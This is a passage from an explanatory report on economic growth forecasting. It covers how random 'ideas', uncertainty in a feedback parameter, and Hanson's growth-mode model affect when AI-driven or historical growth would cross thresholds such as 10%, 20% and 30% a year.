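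He also lists reasons B might differ from its historical value. Running an AI system may cost much more or less than supporting a person, research by AI may have different returns, and people may not want to hand over their tasks.

### How much does chance spread the dates?

Growth would not follow a smooth path, so its course would be uncertain even if forecasters knew the starting rate and B exactly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models this uncertainty for AI software. Improvements, or "ideas", arrive at random moments, and each one multiplies software quality by the same factor. Their average arrival rate is proportional to software quality raised to the power B, so each idea shortens the average wait for the next.

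They use Chan and colleagues' B of 0.39 and starting doubling time of 4.5 months. Without randomness, the singularity arrives after 16.65 months. With randomness, the spread depends on the size of the ideas. The table also shows when an observer could tell that progress was accelerating. Its last column is own arithmetic:

| Improvement from each idea | Months to singularity, 5th to 95th percentile | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Average months left at that point | Rise in the growth rate by then |
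|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 | 1.7-fold |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 | 3-fold |
| 100% | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 | 11-fold |
| 900% | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 | 89-fold |

The date is more uncertain when progress comes from a few large ideas than from many small ones, because random variation averages out over many ideas. The error in months shrinks as the singularity approaches, but only in proportion to the time left. When each idea doubles software quality, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times.

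#### Does chance also spread the gaps?

A similar calculation for world output suggests that chance affects the dates of thresholds more than the gaps between them. If output rises in random steps of 10%, growth starts at 3.5% and B is 0.55, the standard deviation is about nine years for the date of 30% growth, about three years for the gap between 10% and 30%, and just over one year for the gap between 20% and 30% (own arithmetic). Most of the variation arises early, because a step takes 2.8 years on average when growth is 3.5% and about four months when it is 30%.

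Lumpy growth can also meet a threshold too soon. If output grows in steps of 10% and the underlying rate is 10% a year, one step arrives each year on average, but there is an 8% chance that three or more arrive in the same year and raise output by at least 33% (own arithmetic). That would satisfy a test that needs a single year above 30%, even though the underlying rate is only 10%. The real effect should be smaller, because the world economy combines a great many separate improvements, which makes single steps of 10% unlikely.

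#### How early could an observer detect acceleration?

Li and colleagues consider a best case for detection, in which the observer sees every idea arrive, knows the starting rate of arrival, and knows how much sooner each idea would make the next one arrive if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer decides once between steady and accelerating progress, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. When each idea brings only a small improvement, the number of ideas needed grows as the two-thirds power of 1/ℓ, where ℓ = B × ln(1 + h) and h is the improvement from each idea.

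When ideas are small, an observer therefore needs more observations to detect acceleration but can detect it earlier. If an economy growing at 3% behaved like this model, an observer could be confident of acceleration when growth reached about 5% if each idea raised output by 1%, and about 9% if each raised it by 10%. If each idea doubled output, the observer would have to wait until growth was about 40%, which is above all the usual thresholds except a one-year doubling (own arithmetic).

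A real observer would do worse. Li and colleagues point out that people see manuscripts, experiments and model releases, not every effective idea. If the starting rate is unknown, they expect the observer to need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they haven't proved this. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of ideas is enough, because a weak enough acceleration looks like steady growth. They call their figures illustrations, not forecasts, and nothing measurable corresponds directly to idea size.

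#### When B itself is uncertain

Uncertainty about B spreads the dates more than luck does. Li and colleagues assume a distribution for λ/β that matches a published 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Under that assumption, a singularity has a 74% chance of happening. If it happens and progress is smooth, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because the wait is proportional to 1/B and B can be arbitrarily close to zero.

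The gaps between growth thresholds contain the same factor of 1/B, so the average gap would also be infinite for a forecaster who thinks B might be close to zero. That forecaster should quote a median gap instead.

Li and colleagues also consider a version in which each improvement speeds up research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents the singularity. With a delay of three months and their other values, the growth rate of software eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The time between 20% and 30% growth is then 0.58 of the time between 10% and 20%, instead of 0.33 on a hyperbolic path (own arithmetic).

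### What if growth jumps from one steady rate to another?

All the paths so far speed up continuously. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead describes economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, with transitions between them. In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. He combines an old mode x with a new mode y by the formula

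output = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

where the power p sets how abrupt the transition is. If p = 1, the two outputs simply add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson's estimate is 2.4 for the move to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the move to industry, which also helped farming.

His model fits world output since two million BCE with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable parameters, and one of the modes it fits has barely begun.

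If the next growth mode speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's simpler version, which adds four modes together, the doubling time could be anywhere from less than three weeks to four years. He also estimated when the next mode might arrive by assuming that industry would multiply output by the same factor as an earlier mode had. The simpler version gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, and the version he prefers gave 1976 or 1996, so three of the six dates have already passed.

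#### Does history favour jumps?

The early data are too weak to settle whether growth was already accelerating hyperbolically before the Industrial Revolution. Ben Garfinkel's review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, found very little evidence that it was. He thought a one-off transition explained the modern rise in growth at least as well as hyperbolic growth did. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

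Christiano replied that removing bad data should make people less sure of both views. He accepted that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 might be useless, since a 1.5-fold error in the AD 1 population would be enough to hide an acceleration. But growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and three steady modes fit that period badly despite needing more parameters than Roodman's model. The slowdown of recent decades doesn't fit continuous acceleration well, though Christiano noted that Hanson's model doesn't predict it either.

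Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* favors accelerating growth but calls the fit ambiguous. The accelerating-growth and growth-mode views also agree more about the distant future than they seem to. Roodman observes that if each new growth mode made the next one come sooner, the series of jumps would end in a singularity.

#### What a jump does to the gaps

During a transition, growth climbs from the old mode's rate to the new one's along an S-curve, much as it does in models where ideas get harder to find. The gaps depend on the new rate and on how abrupt the transition is. These figures assume that the old economy grows 3% a year (own arithmetic):

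| New mode doubles output every | Its annual growth rate | Transition | From 10% to 20% | From 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 18.9% | outputs add up | never | never |
| 1 year | 100% | outputs add up | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 weeks | far above 100% | outputs add up | 17 days | 9 days |
| 2 weeks | far above 100% | as gradual as the move to industry | 6 months | 3 months |

If the new growth mode doubled output every two weeks, annual data would show growth passing 10%, 20% and 30% in the same year, so the date of each threshold would depend only on when the jump happened. Christiano describes a slower version for AI, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to growth, and one to two years later it adds ten.

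If the new growth mode is slow, the date depends more on the threshold than on anything else. Hanson's two versions of the industrial mode, neither of which involves AI, illustrate this. In the simpler one, industry doubles output every 15 years, which is 4.7% growth, so the economy never reaches 10% unless another mode appears. In the one he prefers, industry doubles output every 6.3 years, or 11.6% growth, but the transition is so gradual that growth reaches 10% only around 2200. Without another mode, growth would never reach a 20% threshold in either version (own arithmetic).
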